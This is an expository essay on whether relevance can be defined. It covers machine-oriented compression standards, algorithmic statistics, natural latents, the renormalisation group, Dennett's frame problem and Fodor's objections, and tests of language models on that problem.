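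### Standards for machine viewers

Engineers are now writing standards for compressing images, video and sound that software will analyse. The Moving Picture Experts Group (MPEG), the committee behind MP3, began work on video coding for machines in July 2019, according to *Recent Advances of End-to-End Video Coding Technologies for AVS Standard Development* (2026). In January 2026, MPEG advanced the standard to a full draft, which it planned to finalise late in the year. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says the standard aims for efficiency in both bit rate and the performance of machine tasks after decoding. Compression is therefore judged by how well software performs a task, instead of by listeners and viewers as it is for music and photographs.

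*Symmetric Entropy-Constrained Video Coding for Machines* (2025) lists methods for compressing video for machine use, including lowering the resolution or frame rate and treating regions of interest separately. For example, a traffic camera could send the road in detail and the sky coarsely. This works well for monitoring traffic, but not for finding out later when smoke first appeared above the rooftops.

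MPEG is also developing a standard for compressing features, the numbers that a network computes partway through a task. *Machines Serve Human* (2025) reports that compressing features often saves much more than compressing video for machines, because it does not preserve pixels for human viewers. But features from a network trained to detect objects may not suit a different task.

*Multi-task Just Recognizable Difference for Video Coding for Machines* (2026) looks for a machine counterpart of the masking threshold, a level of distortion beyond which recognition suffers, for several tasks at once. Such a threshold may not stay valid as long as one for hearing, because engineers can replace a vision network at any time, and the new one may rely on details that the old one ignored. In a technical report on encoders for machine analysis, ISO (2026) claims benefits only for "some machine analysis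 tasks" and advises caution in interpreting the results.

MPEG's call for proposals on audio coding for machines concentrated on lossless methods, which avoid the choice of what to discard, so that one scheme could serve many applications. The 1,822 test recordings came from uses including traffic monitoring, medicine, art and predicting when machinery will need repair. For that last use, a faint rattle that an MP3 encoder would discard might be the first sign of a worn bearing.

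The committee may merge this work into a standard for heart recordings, seismograph readings and other waveforms. MPEG finished that standard in July 2026, and it offers lossless, near-lossless and lossy modes. In early tests, AI programs analysed compressed heart recordings almost as well as uncompressed ones at every compression level tried. This is encouraging for the conditions those programs predict, but if doctors later discover a new warning sign in a faint part of the signal, only the lossless recordings are certain to contain it.

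## A gas in a box: can relevance be defined without a purpose?

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A full description would give three coordinates and three components of velocity for each, or 1.5 × 10²³ numbers. An engineer who knows only the temperature, pressure and volume can still predict how hard the air will push on a piston and how much heat it will give up to a colder room. More detail hardly helps, because each molecule collides billions of times a second and each collision magnifies any error in a forecast of its path. Even a very precise record of the molecules' positions soon becomes useless for predicting anything but averages.

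The engineer's purpose doesn't seem to matter here. When nobody knew which tasks a record would serve, designers could save space only by restricting the tasks. If most large systems had a few quantities like temperature, a designer could keep those and serve nearly every user without asking what they wanted.

John Wentworth, who researches how different minds come to form the same concepts, argued along these lines when someone claimed that lossy compression depends on what you want. He called the claim technically true but less important than it seems, because some compressed information is relevant to far more goals than others. For example, a DNA sequence written as a string in a four-letter alphabet suits a very wide variety of goals, while an MD5 hash of that string, a 128-bit number computed by a fixed scrambling procedure, suits few. A hash can show whether two files are identical,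 but changing one letter changes the whole hash, so the hashes of two closely related genes have no more in common than any other two hashes.

The comparison unfairly favors the string, since a gene of 1,000 letters takes 2,000 bits and the hash only 128. But 64 letters also fit into 128 bits, and a biologist could still compare them with the same stretch of DNA in other species. Another participant in the discussion agreed that a concept such as object permanence might help with any real-world goal, but doubted that this idea extends very far. He wrote that even a 50,000-page book about earwax would leave out details that are critical for some goals.

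### Structure and noise in a single string

Wentworth also pointed out that the shortest lossless description of something doesn't depend on anyone's goal. For a string x, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it is its Kolmogorov complexity, C(x), named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. This quantity requires no probabilities and no user. Kolmogorov proposed describing a string in two parts. The first part specifies a set A that contains the string, and the second picks the string out of the set, which takes log₂|A| bits if the set has |A| members. His structure function,

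h(j) = min log₂|A|, over all sets A that contain x and have C(A) ≤ j

gives the fewest bits left for the second part when the first may use up to j bits.

Suppose a record of 1,000 coin flips contains 700 heads in no particular order. The set of all 1,000-flip records is easy to describe, but picking out the right one takes another 1,000 bits. Stating the number of heads takes about 10 bits and reduces that 1,000 to 876, which saves 114 bits overall. No further fact about the record shortens the total. Stating that the first flip was heads, for instance, only moves information from the part that picks out the record to the part that describes the set. The number of heads is the structure, and the 876 bits that give the order of the flips are the random remainder.

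This field is called algorithmic statistics. Its test for a good set is the randomness deficiency, log₂|A| − C(x|A), where C(x|A) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given A. If the deficiency is near zero, no simple property distinguishes the string from most members of the set. The record above has a deficiency of about 114 bits in the set of all records, because most of them have nearly equal numbers of heads and tails. Its deficiency is about zero in the set of records with 700 heads. For a gas, the first part would give the volume, the number of molecules and their total energy, and the second would identify one arrangement of the molecules. The entropy of the gas is proportional to the logarithm of the number of possible arrangements.

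Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, extend this idea to any distortion measure that meets some mild conditions. They define the rate needed for one particular string as

r(δ) = min C(y), over all copies y with d(x, y) ≤ δ

Shannon's function describes a whole source, but here each string has its own curve, and the curves differ widely. For a fair coin, raising the permitted share of wrong flips from a sixth to a third cuts Shannon's rate from 0.35 bits per flip to 0.08. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that for some strings, allowing the same increase in errors saves almost no bits. They also prove that, among copies of a given complexity, the one with the least distortion is nearly the best fit, as measured by randomness deficiency. It shares more of the original's simple properties than the other copies do.

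Compression can therefore remove noise. If someone flips a few random bits in a simple string, the simplest string within that many flips of the result is a good candidate for the original. In one experiment, researchers added noise to a black-and-white picture of a cross. An exact copy of the noisy picture took about 3,100 bits. The best copy using about 250 bits differed from the clean cross in only three pixels, and any further bits went into reproducing the noise. The distortion fell steeply up to that point and then levelled off, so the researchers could have found that point without seeing the clean cross.

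No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the experiment substituted a compressor similar to bzip2. Vereshchagin and Vitányi acknowledge that the resulting errors can be large and are in principle unknowable. De Rooij and Vitányi's *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* still reports good results for several kinds of data, although the search for good copies was slow. The theorems also ignore terms that grow with the logarithm of the string's length. For 1,000 flips, that is about 10 bits, as many as it takes to record the number of heads, so the guarantees only become useful when there is more structure to find.

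The cross was a favourable test, because the researchers had added the noise themselves and wanted it removed. They had also chosen to measure distortion by the number of wrong pixels. Kolmogorov's original version avoids that choice by measuring distortion as log₂|A|, the number of bits needed to finish the description. But under that measure, a house number drawn at random from 0 to 7 has no structure beyond its range. All its binary digits count as noise, including the one that makes it odd or even, so the structure doesn't help someone who needs to know which side of the street the house is on. The Hutter Prize's organisers had a similar doubt when they declined to say which misspellings were noise.

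### Summaries that any part reveals

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell look for relevance in what different parts of the world have in common. Their paper *Natural Latents* (2025) concerns latent variables, quantities that a model uses to explain observations without observing them directly, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose a system has two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

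Mediation: I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0

Redundancy: H(Λ|X₁) = 0 and H(Λ|X₂) = 0

Mediation means that, given Λ, neither part provides any further information about the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to determine Λ. Mediation prevents the summary from omitting anything the parts share, and redundancy prevents it from including anything found in only one of them. In practice, Λ will miss both conditions by small amounts, which are measured in bits. With more than two parts, all of them must be independent given Λ, and each must be enough to determine Λ.

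Suppose one coin is flipped many times, with every bias equally likely beforehand. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because once it is known, earlier flips don't help predict later ones. But a single flip reveals very little about the bias, and any two flips share only 0.08 bits of information. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping the observations. If X₁ is the first 1,000 flips and X₂ is the next 1,000, either batch gives the bias to within about three percentage points.

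They calculate the figures for a coarser latent, whether most of the first 1,000 flips were heads. Someone who has seen only the second batch can nearly always tell whether they were. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, mostly from nearly fair coins, whose two batches may have different majorities. This latent therefore comes close to satisfying redundancy. It fails mediation, though, because it doesn't distinguish a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from one that lands heads 90% of the time. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for only 0.9 of them.

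The exact bias has the opposite fault, since no finite number of flips determines it. An estimate rounded to, say, the nearest tenth is a compromise. With finer rounding, the batches have less information in common beyond the estimate, but their estimates are more likely to round to different values. Even in this textbook case, the bias is only approximately natural.

For a gas in equilibrium, the parts can be chunks much smaller than the box that still contain huge numbers of molecules. Every chunk gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. Collisions quickly scramble all other information, so chunks that are not too close together are nearly independent once the temperature is known. The parts can also be the same gas at two different times. Wentworth and Lorell's introductory post, also called *Natural Latents*, identifies the average energy as the natural latent in that case.

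The conditions can also pick out quantities that the engineer's three readings omit. Air in which one molecule in a thousand is carbon monoxide can have the same temperature, pressure and volume as clean air, but it can kill someone within hours. Any chunk of the gas reveals the proportion of carbon monoxide, so that proportion belongs in the natural latent along with the temperature.

### Translating between observers

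Natural latents support the idea that some information is relevant to everyone. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two parts of the world. They agree on where one part ends and the other begins, and on the probability of every possible observation. Their latents may be completely different, but each satisfies mediation in its own model. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out Alice's.

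The proof is short in the exact case. We can calculate Alice's latent from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results are always equal. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two results are too. Independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

If Bob's latent fails mediation by ε₁ bits and Alice's fails redundancy by ε₂ bits, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. In the coin example, Bob's latent could be the exact bias and Alice's could be the majority result in the first batch. Mediation then holds exactly and redundancy fails by 0.058 bits, so Bob's latent determines Alice's to within about 0.12 bits. This direction of the theorem doesn't require Alice's latent to satisfy mediation.

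The converse also holds. If Alice's latent satisfies mediation and she wants a guarantee that it can be expressed in terms of any latent Bob might use, hers must be natural. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must then be a function of each one alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both observers use natural latents, each can calculate the other's.

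A natural latent is therefore part of every summary that explains how the parts are related. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity will often come to represent it when they need to predict one part from another. This is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition, and the theorem guarantees a translation only if the latent already exists and Alice's and Bob's predictions already agree. Small differences between their predictions can sometimes break the guarantee, which is a serious limitation for observers who know different amounts about the world.

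The 2025 theorem uses a stricter form of redundancy than the earlier version, which required only that, given one part, the other added no information about the latent, even if the parts did not determine the latent exactly. A reader gave the example of a bathroom in which the temperature determines both whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. If both change at the same temperature, you can learn as much about the temperature from either observation as from both, but you can't learn its exact value. A coarser latent, whether the temperature is above or below that point, satisfies the stricter condition.

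Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that such a coarser latent exists, with comparable error, whenever the looser conditions approximately hold. They published a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but Alfred and Jeremy reported a fatal flaw in it in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the flawed step and posted a new proof in August 2026, which other researchers have had little time to check. The translation theorem does not depend on the conjecture, because it assumes the stricter condition. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* separately proves the theorem's central step.

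### What survives at a distance

Physicists use "relevant" as a technical term in the renormalisation group, a method for studying matter at different scales. The method repeatedly replaces a detailed model with a coarser one, for example by replacing each block of neighbouring atoms with a single average. Some features of the original become more important at each step and others fade. Physicists call the features that grow in importance relevant, because only those affect how the material behaves at large scales.

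In *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2021) connected this meaning with the information bottleneck, in which a summary must preserve information about a chosen variable Y. Here X is a small patch of material and Y is a region far away from it. For systems that a field theory can describe, they showed that the best compressed summary of X keeps the quantities with the lowest scaling dimensions, meaning those whose correlations fade most slowly with distance, and they confirmed their predictions numerically.

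The Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, shows how strong this selection can be. In two dimensions, at the temperature where the grid is about to become magnetised, the correlation between the directions of two magnets falls as the distance to the power −¼, while the correlation between local energies falls as the distance to the power −2. At 100 times the distance, the first is about 3 times weaker and the second is 10,000 times weaker. A distant observer therefore learns far more from the average direction in a patch than from the patch's energy.

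This explains precisely why a few averages suffice for predictions at a distance, but the designer still has to choose Y. Most forms of renormalisation need a choice too. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) notes that they require the system's features to be ordered in advance, such as from small to large scales. The distant region is a good choice of Y for an engineer outside the box, but someone studying the atoms in the patch may be interested in exactly the details that fade with distance.

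### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, which he derived in 1969, seems to rule out any neutral way of deciding what matters. It states that any two distinct objects have the same number of properties in common if all possible properties count equally. For a duckling and two swans, each property can be treated as the set of animals that have it, which gives eight possible sets, including the empty set and the set of all three. Any two of the animals appear together in exactly two of these sets, the one containing only that pair and the one containing all three. By this count, the duckling is as similar to either swan as the swans are to each other.

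Given n objects, there are 2ⁿ possible properties, and every pair of objects shares a quarter of them. A lossy code has to give some different originals the same record, and the theorem implies that no pair is better to merge than any other unless some properties count more than others. This is consistent with the earlier result that storage must be lossless to serve every possible task.

Most people would object that "being either the duckling or the first swan" is hardly a property. Both proposals make that objection precise by weighting properties. Algorithmic statistics favours properties with short descriptions. The even numbers below 1,000 form a simple set, while most sets of 500 numbers below 1,000 have no description much shorter than a list. But the length of a description depends on the programming language. Translating between two general-purpose languages lengthens a description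 by at most a fixed number of bits, which is negligible for a very long string but could change which properties are favoured when there are only three birds to compare.

Natural latents capture properties that recur in several parts of a system, so someone has to choose the parts and what to measure in them. A reader of the introductory post on natural latents thought this was circular. One might find the cluster of dogs by comparing animals' genomes, fur and barking, but choosing those features already requires some understanding of dogs. Wentworth replied that definitions can refer to each other and still narrow down the answer. A clustering program assigns animals to groups using the groups' averages and calculates those averages from the animals in each group, and usually only a few groupings satisfy both rules. He granted that choosing the features is a separate problem, and his approach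 depends on different reasonable choices producing the same clusters.

That reply works well when the clusters are stable. Dogs differ from cats in so many ways that leaving out fur or barking would barely change the clusters. The reply is less helpful for a property that shows up in only one measurement, such as an allergy.

Another reader objected that the conditions admit arbitrary things. If Alice draws some green lines and Bob copies them, the exact pattern of lines is a natural latent between the two drawings. A defender replied that the arbitrary part was the choice of these two drawings. If many artists copied the lines, and business owners liked to hang the copies, a visitor who saw the pattern in a house could infer something about its owner. This is true, but the latent's value then depends on what else the pattern predicts, which the two conditions don't measure. Wentworth and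 Lorell present natural latents as a foundation for richer structures, so they don't claim that every natural latent is a useful concept.

The conditions also exclude some useful concepts. A single atom isn't enough to tell that it belongs to a dog, so "dog" fails strict redundancy at the level of atoms. One might instead require that most random samples of 2% of the atoms be enough to recognise the dog. Wentworth reported that the obvious version of this rule fails, because one can construct systems in which a fact can be determined from any 2% of the variables but no single variable gives any information about it. Such systems require enormous variables, so limiting the size of the variables might fix the rule.

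### The password

Suppose a computer holds a year of routine messages and one password, 12 characters chosen at random from the 94 that a keyboard can type. The password takes 79 bits to store, and almost certainly no program much shorter than that can print it. Algorithmic statistics therefore treats it as 12 random characters and counts all 79 bits as noise. A natural latent also leaves the password out, because it appears in only one place and nothing else in the store reveals it. A summary built on either principle would drop the password and lock the owner out. A good password has to be random and recorded in few places, so it is excluded because of the features that make it useful.

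One reply is that the password isn't found in only one place, because the server that checks it must also hold some record of it. If the two parts of the system are the owner's file and the server's database, the password is information they share, as the green lines were. But whoever summarises the file then has to know that this server matters, which requires knowing what the owner wants to do. Copying can also make any information redundant. A page of random digits and its photocopy have all the digits as a natural latent, whether or not anyone will ever need them.

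Redundancy can even be a reason to delete something. If any chunk of a gas reveals the temperature, a person who loses the reading can take another, whereas a deleted password with no copy can't be recovered. Information that exists only in one record may therefore deserve more protection than information available everywhere, although most unique information, such as the position of one molecule, is worthless.

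A different reply comes from Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which is related to natural latents and sorts information into separate variables according to which observations each one helps to explain. For a series of coin flips, one variable holds the coin's bias and others hold what is specific to each flip. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* explains that noise stays attached to the observations it affects, and that the variables together must allow exact recovery of every observation. The password would therefore be kept in its own variable.

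This is a sensible way to organise a memory, because someone with a question can retrieve a few compartments without reading the rest. But the password survives only because nothing is discarded. If there is room for only some of the compartments, the owner still has to decide which to keep. Relevance in this theory also depends on which observations are given at the outset. *Condensation and Relevance* describes the contribution relation, which works like a library's card catalogue and shows which variables bear on which of those observations. The observations act as a set of questions that somebody has to supply.

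The best defence of both proposals is the weaker claim that they identify widely useful information. Wentworth argued that some information serves many more goals than other information, and a password that opens one account is not a counterexample to that. The proposals identify such information well for gases, coins and clean pictures with added noise. A designer who knows nothing about the users would be wise to start with such summaries.

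They do not define relevance, because a fact can be decisive for one person without being simple, repeated or informative about anything else in the data. A reader of the introductory post made a related point about the word "stop". Many different sounds count as that word, and a good summary would group them, but the word is useful because other people respond to it. Similarly, the password matters because a server will open an account when the account's owner types it.

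## Dennett's robot and the bomb: can relevance be formalised at all?

An agent that stored everything would still have to find the few facts relevant to its next action and ignore the rest. Ignoring a fact is less drastic than discarding it, because the agent can return to it later, but both require a way of telling what matters. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1984) shows how hard this is in *Cognitive Wheels*, with a story about three robots.

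The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon out will also bring the bomb.

The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the consequences of an action before taking it. Outside the same room, it proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes just after the robot begins to prove that the wagon's wheels will turn more times than there are wheels.

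The designers then teach a third robot, R2D1, to label each consequence as relevant or irrelevant and to ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room. When they shout at it to do something, it answers that it is ignoring thousands of irrelevant consequences, listing each one as soon as it finds it, and the bomb goes off again.

R2D1 fails because it has to derive each consequence before labelling it. Suppose deriving a consequence takes a millisecond, judging it takes another, and the bomb will explode in a minute. R1D1 can get through 60,000 consequences in that time, and R2D1 only 30,000. The labels might save time later, when the robot thinks harder about the consequences it has kept, but it never reaches that stage.

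Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer whom Dennett quotes, explained the failure in terms of logic. Axioms only permit conclusions, so adding one never removes any. A designer who adds axioms about relevance still gets all the unwanted theorems, plus theorems stating that they are irrelevant. Dennett concluded that a robot must work with a well-chosen part of its knowledge and choose that part without going through everything it knows.

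More accurate knowledge would not solve the problem. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect. The chance that the wheels will make an audible noise is 0.7864, the chance that the door opens inwards is 0.5, and the chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon is 0.997. The robot still has to pick out the probability about the bomb from all the others. If it chose by entropy, it would pick the wrong one, because the door carries a full bit of uncertainty and the bomb only 0.03 bits.

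### What an action leaves unchanged

Dennett called this difficulty the frame problem, but the term originally meant something narrower. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced it in 1969, after trying to prove in logic that someone who looks up a telephone number and dials it will end up talking to the person at the other end. To complete the proof, they had to add the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

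The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler example with two rules. One states that painting an object changes its colour to that of the paint, and the other that moving an object changes its position to the new place. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object in the garden is blue, but the rules prove only that it is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour. The designer can add "frame axioms", such as one stating that moving an object does not affect its colour. With M kinds of action and N properties, this takes almost M × N axioms, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties.

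A single rule could replace the separate statements of what each action leaves unchanged: an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. But this rule has an open-ended list of exceptions. For example, moving an object doesn't usually change its colour, but moving it into a pot of paint does. In classical logic, a new premise can never cancel an earlier conclusion, so researchers developed non-monotonic logics, which allow this. Early versions gave counter-intuitive results even in simple cases, and a full solution also has to cover simultaneous actions and indirect effects, such as a bomb that moves with its wagon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the narrow logical problem as "more-or-less solved".

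The philosopher Jerry Fodor questioned the idea behind the rule, that most things stay the same when someone acts. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe. Logic can express this change in one line, so the example is no obstacle to the narrow solution. But "most things" has a definite meaning only after someone has chosen which properties count, as the ugly duckling theorem also implies.

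Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers the philosophers' objections only superficially related to the original frame problem. Dennett admitted that he was appropriating the term for what Hayes called "the whole pudding". The wider problem needs an answer whatever we call it. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as explaining how a system can, without magic, think and act in ways that are sensitive to what is relevant in context.

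Someone who says that relevance cannot be formalised may mean that no fixed list covers the relevant facts for every situation, that no efficient procedure can always find them, or that nobody can define exactly what "relevant" means. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

### Fodor and the whole body of belief

A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard should update its record of where the cup is, and of where any spoon in the cup is, but not its record of the room's temperature. Most traditional AI programs use what the AI researcher Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. They change the records the action directly concerns and leave the rest alone. This takes little computation, but the robot may overlook the spoon. Fodor asked how the robot could ever tell that it had revised everything that needed revising, and called this "Hamlet's problem: when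 to stop thinking".

Telling the robot to consider only what is relevant does not help, because relevance depends on the task. After taking a cup from a cupboard, a robot making tea needs to know that it can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf is bare where the cup stood. The designer could write a list of relevant facts for each kind of situation, but the robot would then have to recognise which situation it was in. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, argued that it could do so only by picking out the relevant features of a broader situation. That would require another list, and so on without end.

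Fodor's main argument is that any belief could turn out to be relevant to any other, as in science, where evidence from one field may decide a question in another. A belief's relevance also depends on the agent's other beliefs. The belief that a neighbour left a key is irrelevant to making tea until the robot runs out of milk and remembers that the neighbour has some. A rule that examines beliefs one at a time would miss this connection. A million beliefs form about 500 billion pairs, and even checking every pair could miss a connection that depends on three beliefs. Fodor saw this as a fundamental barrier to explaining human thought as computation.

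His argument against a fixed list is convincing, since no belief is irrelevant to every possible task, but it doesn't show that the robot has to examine every belief. A search engine can find all the pages that mention both "banana" and "mandolin" among several billion in a fraction of a second, because it has indexed them beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example and objects that the user has already supplied the two words, whereas the difficulty is realising that bananas and mandolins matter. The objection is fair, but one relevant fact often leads to another. A robot that has run out of milk can look up "milk" and find the neighbour, then look up the neighbour and find the key.

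No procedure could be fast in every conceivable situation. Suppose a door opens only for one setting of 40 switches. Every switch matters, but flipping one almost never has a visible effect, so someone who does not know the setting may have to try 2^40 combinations, about a trillion. Most problems in a kitchen offer more clues than this, so the example does not rule out a procedure that is fast there.

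### Filters that are good enough

McDermott pointed out that people make mistakes too. A chess novice can know the rules and still miss their consequences. In Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality, agents with limited time rely on heuristics, rough methods that usually work well enough. A robot that always checked what else was on an object before moving it would have noticed Dennett's bomb. Like a person, it might still miss a bomb wired to the wagon from outside.

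Dennett agrees that people plan carelessly, and suggests that they stay out of trouble partly by remembering how others got into it and by checking their progress often. But he questions where a machine would get its heuristics. Minsky and Roger Schank had proposed equipping programs with stereotyped situations, called frames or scripts, that specified what to expect and what to notice. Such programs handled the variations their designers had anticipated well, but could not recover when events departed further from the script. A designer then had to add a patch, and was therefore solving the frame problem for the program. Fodor similarly objects that bounded rationality allows an agent to stop looking somewhere but doesn't specify where.

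Natural selection can set the stopping point by favouring animals that ignore harmless differences, without any animal reasoning about which differences are harmless. The resulting filter may be fast and usually right in familiar surroundings but fail when they change, as when the forager moves to a forest with a new poisonous mushroom.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, first published in 1986, defines relevance in a way that can also be used to filter information. Information is more relevant to a person the more it usefully changes their beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. A traveller who wants to know when the next train leaves can find out from the answer "7.42" or from a complete timetable. Both have the same effect on the traveller's plans, but the short answer is more relevant because it takes less effort. *Relevance in Mind*, which introduces a collection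 of research on the theory, describes it as a testable model of both communication and cognition.

This account of relevance works best for communication. A listener can usually stop at the first interpretation that makes a remark worth hearing, because the speaker chose the words with the listener in mind. Nobody chose the contents of R2D1's memory to suit its task. The robot has to work out the effect of "the bomb is on the wagon" to learn that the effect is large, and doing this for every fact takes too long.

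The theory does count against the claim that relevance cannot be defined. Decision theory defines it more exactly when the decision is known. The value of learning a fact is the expected payoff of an agent that can learn it before choosing, minus the expected payoff of one that has to choose without it. Suppose that saving the battery gains 100 points, an explosion loses 1,000, leaving the battery behind scores zero, and the bomb is equally likely to be on the wagon or elsewhere in the room. Pulling out the wagon blindly has an expected payoff of ½·100 − ½·1,000 = −450, so the robot should leave the battery behind and score zero. If it can first learn where the bomb is, it will pull out the wagon half the time, for an expected payoff of 50. Learning the bomb's location is therefore worth 50 points, while learning the colour of the walls is worth nothing.

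This definition requires someone to supply the payoffs, as the distortion criterion for a single decision did. It also accommodates Fodor's point, because facts that are worthless separately can be very valuable together, like those about the neighbour's milk and the neighbour's key. But calculating the value of every fact, let alone every combination, is the kind of work R2D1 had no time to finish.

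### A theory of the process instead

John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks science should explain how organisms pick out what matters instead of trying to say what relevance is. In *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (2012), Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards call this process relevance realisation. They argue that the need to explain it arises throughout cognitive science, and offer the beginnings of a theory.

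A listener's notes on one of Vervaeke's lectures, *Ep. 30*, outline why he thinks there can be no scientific theory of relevance itself. Science generalises about categories whose members are alike. A chemist who measures the melting point of one piece of pure gold knows the melting point of every other piece. But things that can be relevant, such as a bomb on a wagon, a spoon in a cup and a neighbour's key, have nothing in common that would let us predict which fact will matter next.

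*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl, Vervaeke and colleagues, 2024) compares relevance to evolutionary fitness. No trait makes an organism fit in every environment. Thick fur is useful in the Arctic but a burden in the desert. Biologists can still explain how variation and selection adapt organisms to their surroundings. Similarly, a theory of relevance realisation would describe how an agent keeps adjusting what it attends to.

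Vervaeke models this on the control of bodily arousal, in which two parts of the nervous system pull in opposite directions and together keep arousal suited to the situation. In the lecture *Ep. 31 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, he proposes efficiency and resilience as the main standards an agent has to balance. An agent that keeps checking its surroundings will notice the smell of smoke, which it might miss if it attended only to its current task, but it will work less efficiently.

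The comparison with fitness supports a weaker conclusion than Vervaeke's. It shows that relevant facts need not share any intrinsic property, which is another reason a fixed list will fail. But biologists can define fitness, roughly as an organism's expected number of offspring, even though no single trait produces it everywhere. Similarly, the definition of a fact's value refers to an agent's beliefs and payoffs, not to a feature that all relevant facts share.

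### Is it computation?

Jaeger and colleagues make the stronger claim that relevance realisation is not computation. They distinguish small worlds, in which every problem is well defined, as in chess, from the large world in which organisms live. Nobody can define in advance a mathematical set of all the features of the large world that might matter. A program that searched for the right features would first have to decide where to search, which is another search problem, and so on. They argue that heuristics do not end this regress, because an agent must recognise what kind of problem it faces before choosing a heuristic.

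They also hold that only a being with goals of its own can find anything relevant. Organisms have such goals because they have to keep themselves alive, whereas a program's goals come from outside it. Their simplest example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from poison.

The bacterium is an awkward case for the regress argument. Jaeger and colleagues describe its responses as habits with very little flexibility, evolved through trial and error over countless generations. If inherited habits can end the regress for a bacterium, training could in principle end it for a machine. Jaeger and colleagues reply that even when a program learns without explicit instruction, its designers have supplied the frame indirectly. This may show that nothing matters to the machine itself, but not that it will select badly, since a program could bring up the right allergy for a nurse without having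 anything at stake.

An algorithm does not need a complete list of the cases it will meet. A spelling checker, for example, works on sentences that nobody has listed in advance. Jaeger and colleagues invoke Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent set of axioms and rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They ask whether it is surprising that the large world cannot be completely formalised if mathematics cannot. The analogy is suggestive, but the theorems do not show that organisms can do something that algorithms cannot. Jaeger and colleagues accept that programs can imitate relevance realisation, although never completely, and an engineer who needs only a good filter can accept that limit.

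### Do language models answer the frame problem?

Dennett's robots store their knowledge as sentences and reason from them step by step. Much of the frame problem's difficulty comes from this design, though some philosophers argue that the problem also arises for neural networks. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built machines that reacted to their surroundings more directly. Dreyfus thought these machines "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they responded only to fixed features and not to changes in what those features meant. Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed in 2005 that many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel and a shared workspace combines their contributions, so no central process has to determine what is relevant.

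Language models also select information without explicit rules about relevance. A mechanism called attention assigns a weight to each earlier token in the context window, which is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The weight determines how much that token affects the processing of the current one. The model calculates these weights afresh for each text, using numbers learned in training, so it can connect "bank" with "river" in one sentence and with "loan" in another.

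*Noosemia* (2025), a paper about why people attribute intentions to AI systems, describes attention as encoding "distributed patterns of relevance". It presents language models as a computational form of holism, in which the meaning of each word depends on the whole context. If this is right, a computer can let any part of a text influence any other, which Fodor's argument might seem to rule out. It does so largely by brute force. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, or about 5 billion pairs for a text of 100,000 tokens, which is practical on fast hardware. R2D1 could not use this method because the consequences of an action, unlike the tokens in a text, are endless.

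*Machines of Meaning* (2024) takes the opposite view and describes a "prediction frame problem". It argues that language keeps changing, but a model can process only the symbols its architecture allows for, is limited to its training data and cannot keep learning incrementally. This fairly describes a model whose trained parameters stay fixed during use, but it understates what a model can do with new information in its context window.

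Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, provides some evidence on both points. She told 13 language models about an invented object, a "kluben", that is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light, and asked them to write about it and explain how its properties fit together. Several commercial models scored consistently high, so the new word did not hinder them much.

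To test the models on the frame problem, Oka asked them to act as a city guide and direct someone to the library. Oka listed ten facts, including a broken-down car, an apartment building that might collapse, train delays and mimosa in bloom, and asked which they could ignore. Oka then added that a path near a café had closed and that the visitor also wanted to take a train to a museum, so the train delays, which might not affect a walk to the library, now mattered. Each model had five attempts, and Oka marked the answers out of 60, with points for selecting relevant information and for adapting to the changes. Several commercial models again did well, while the open models, which were all small, had varied results.

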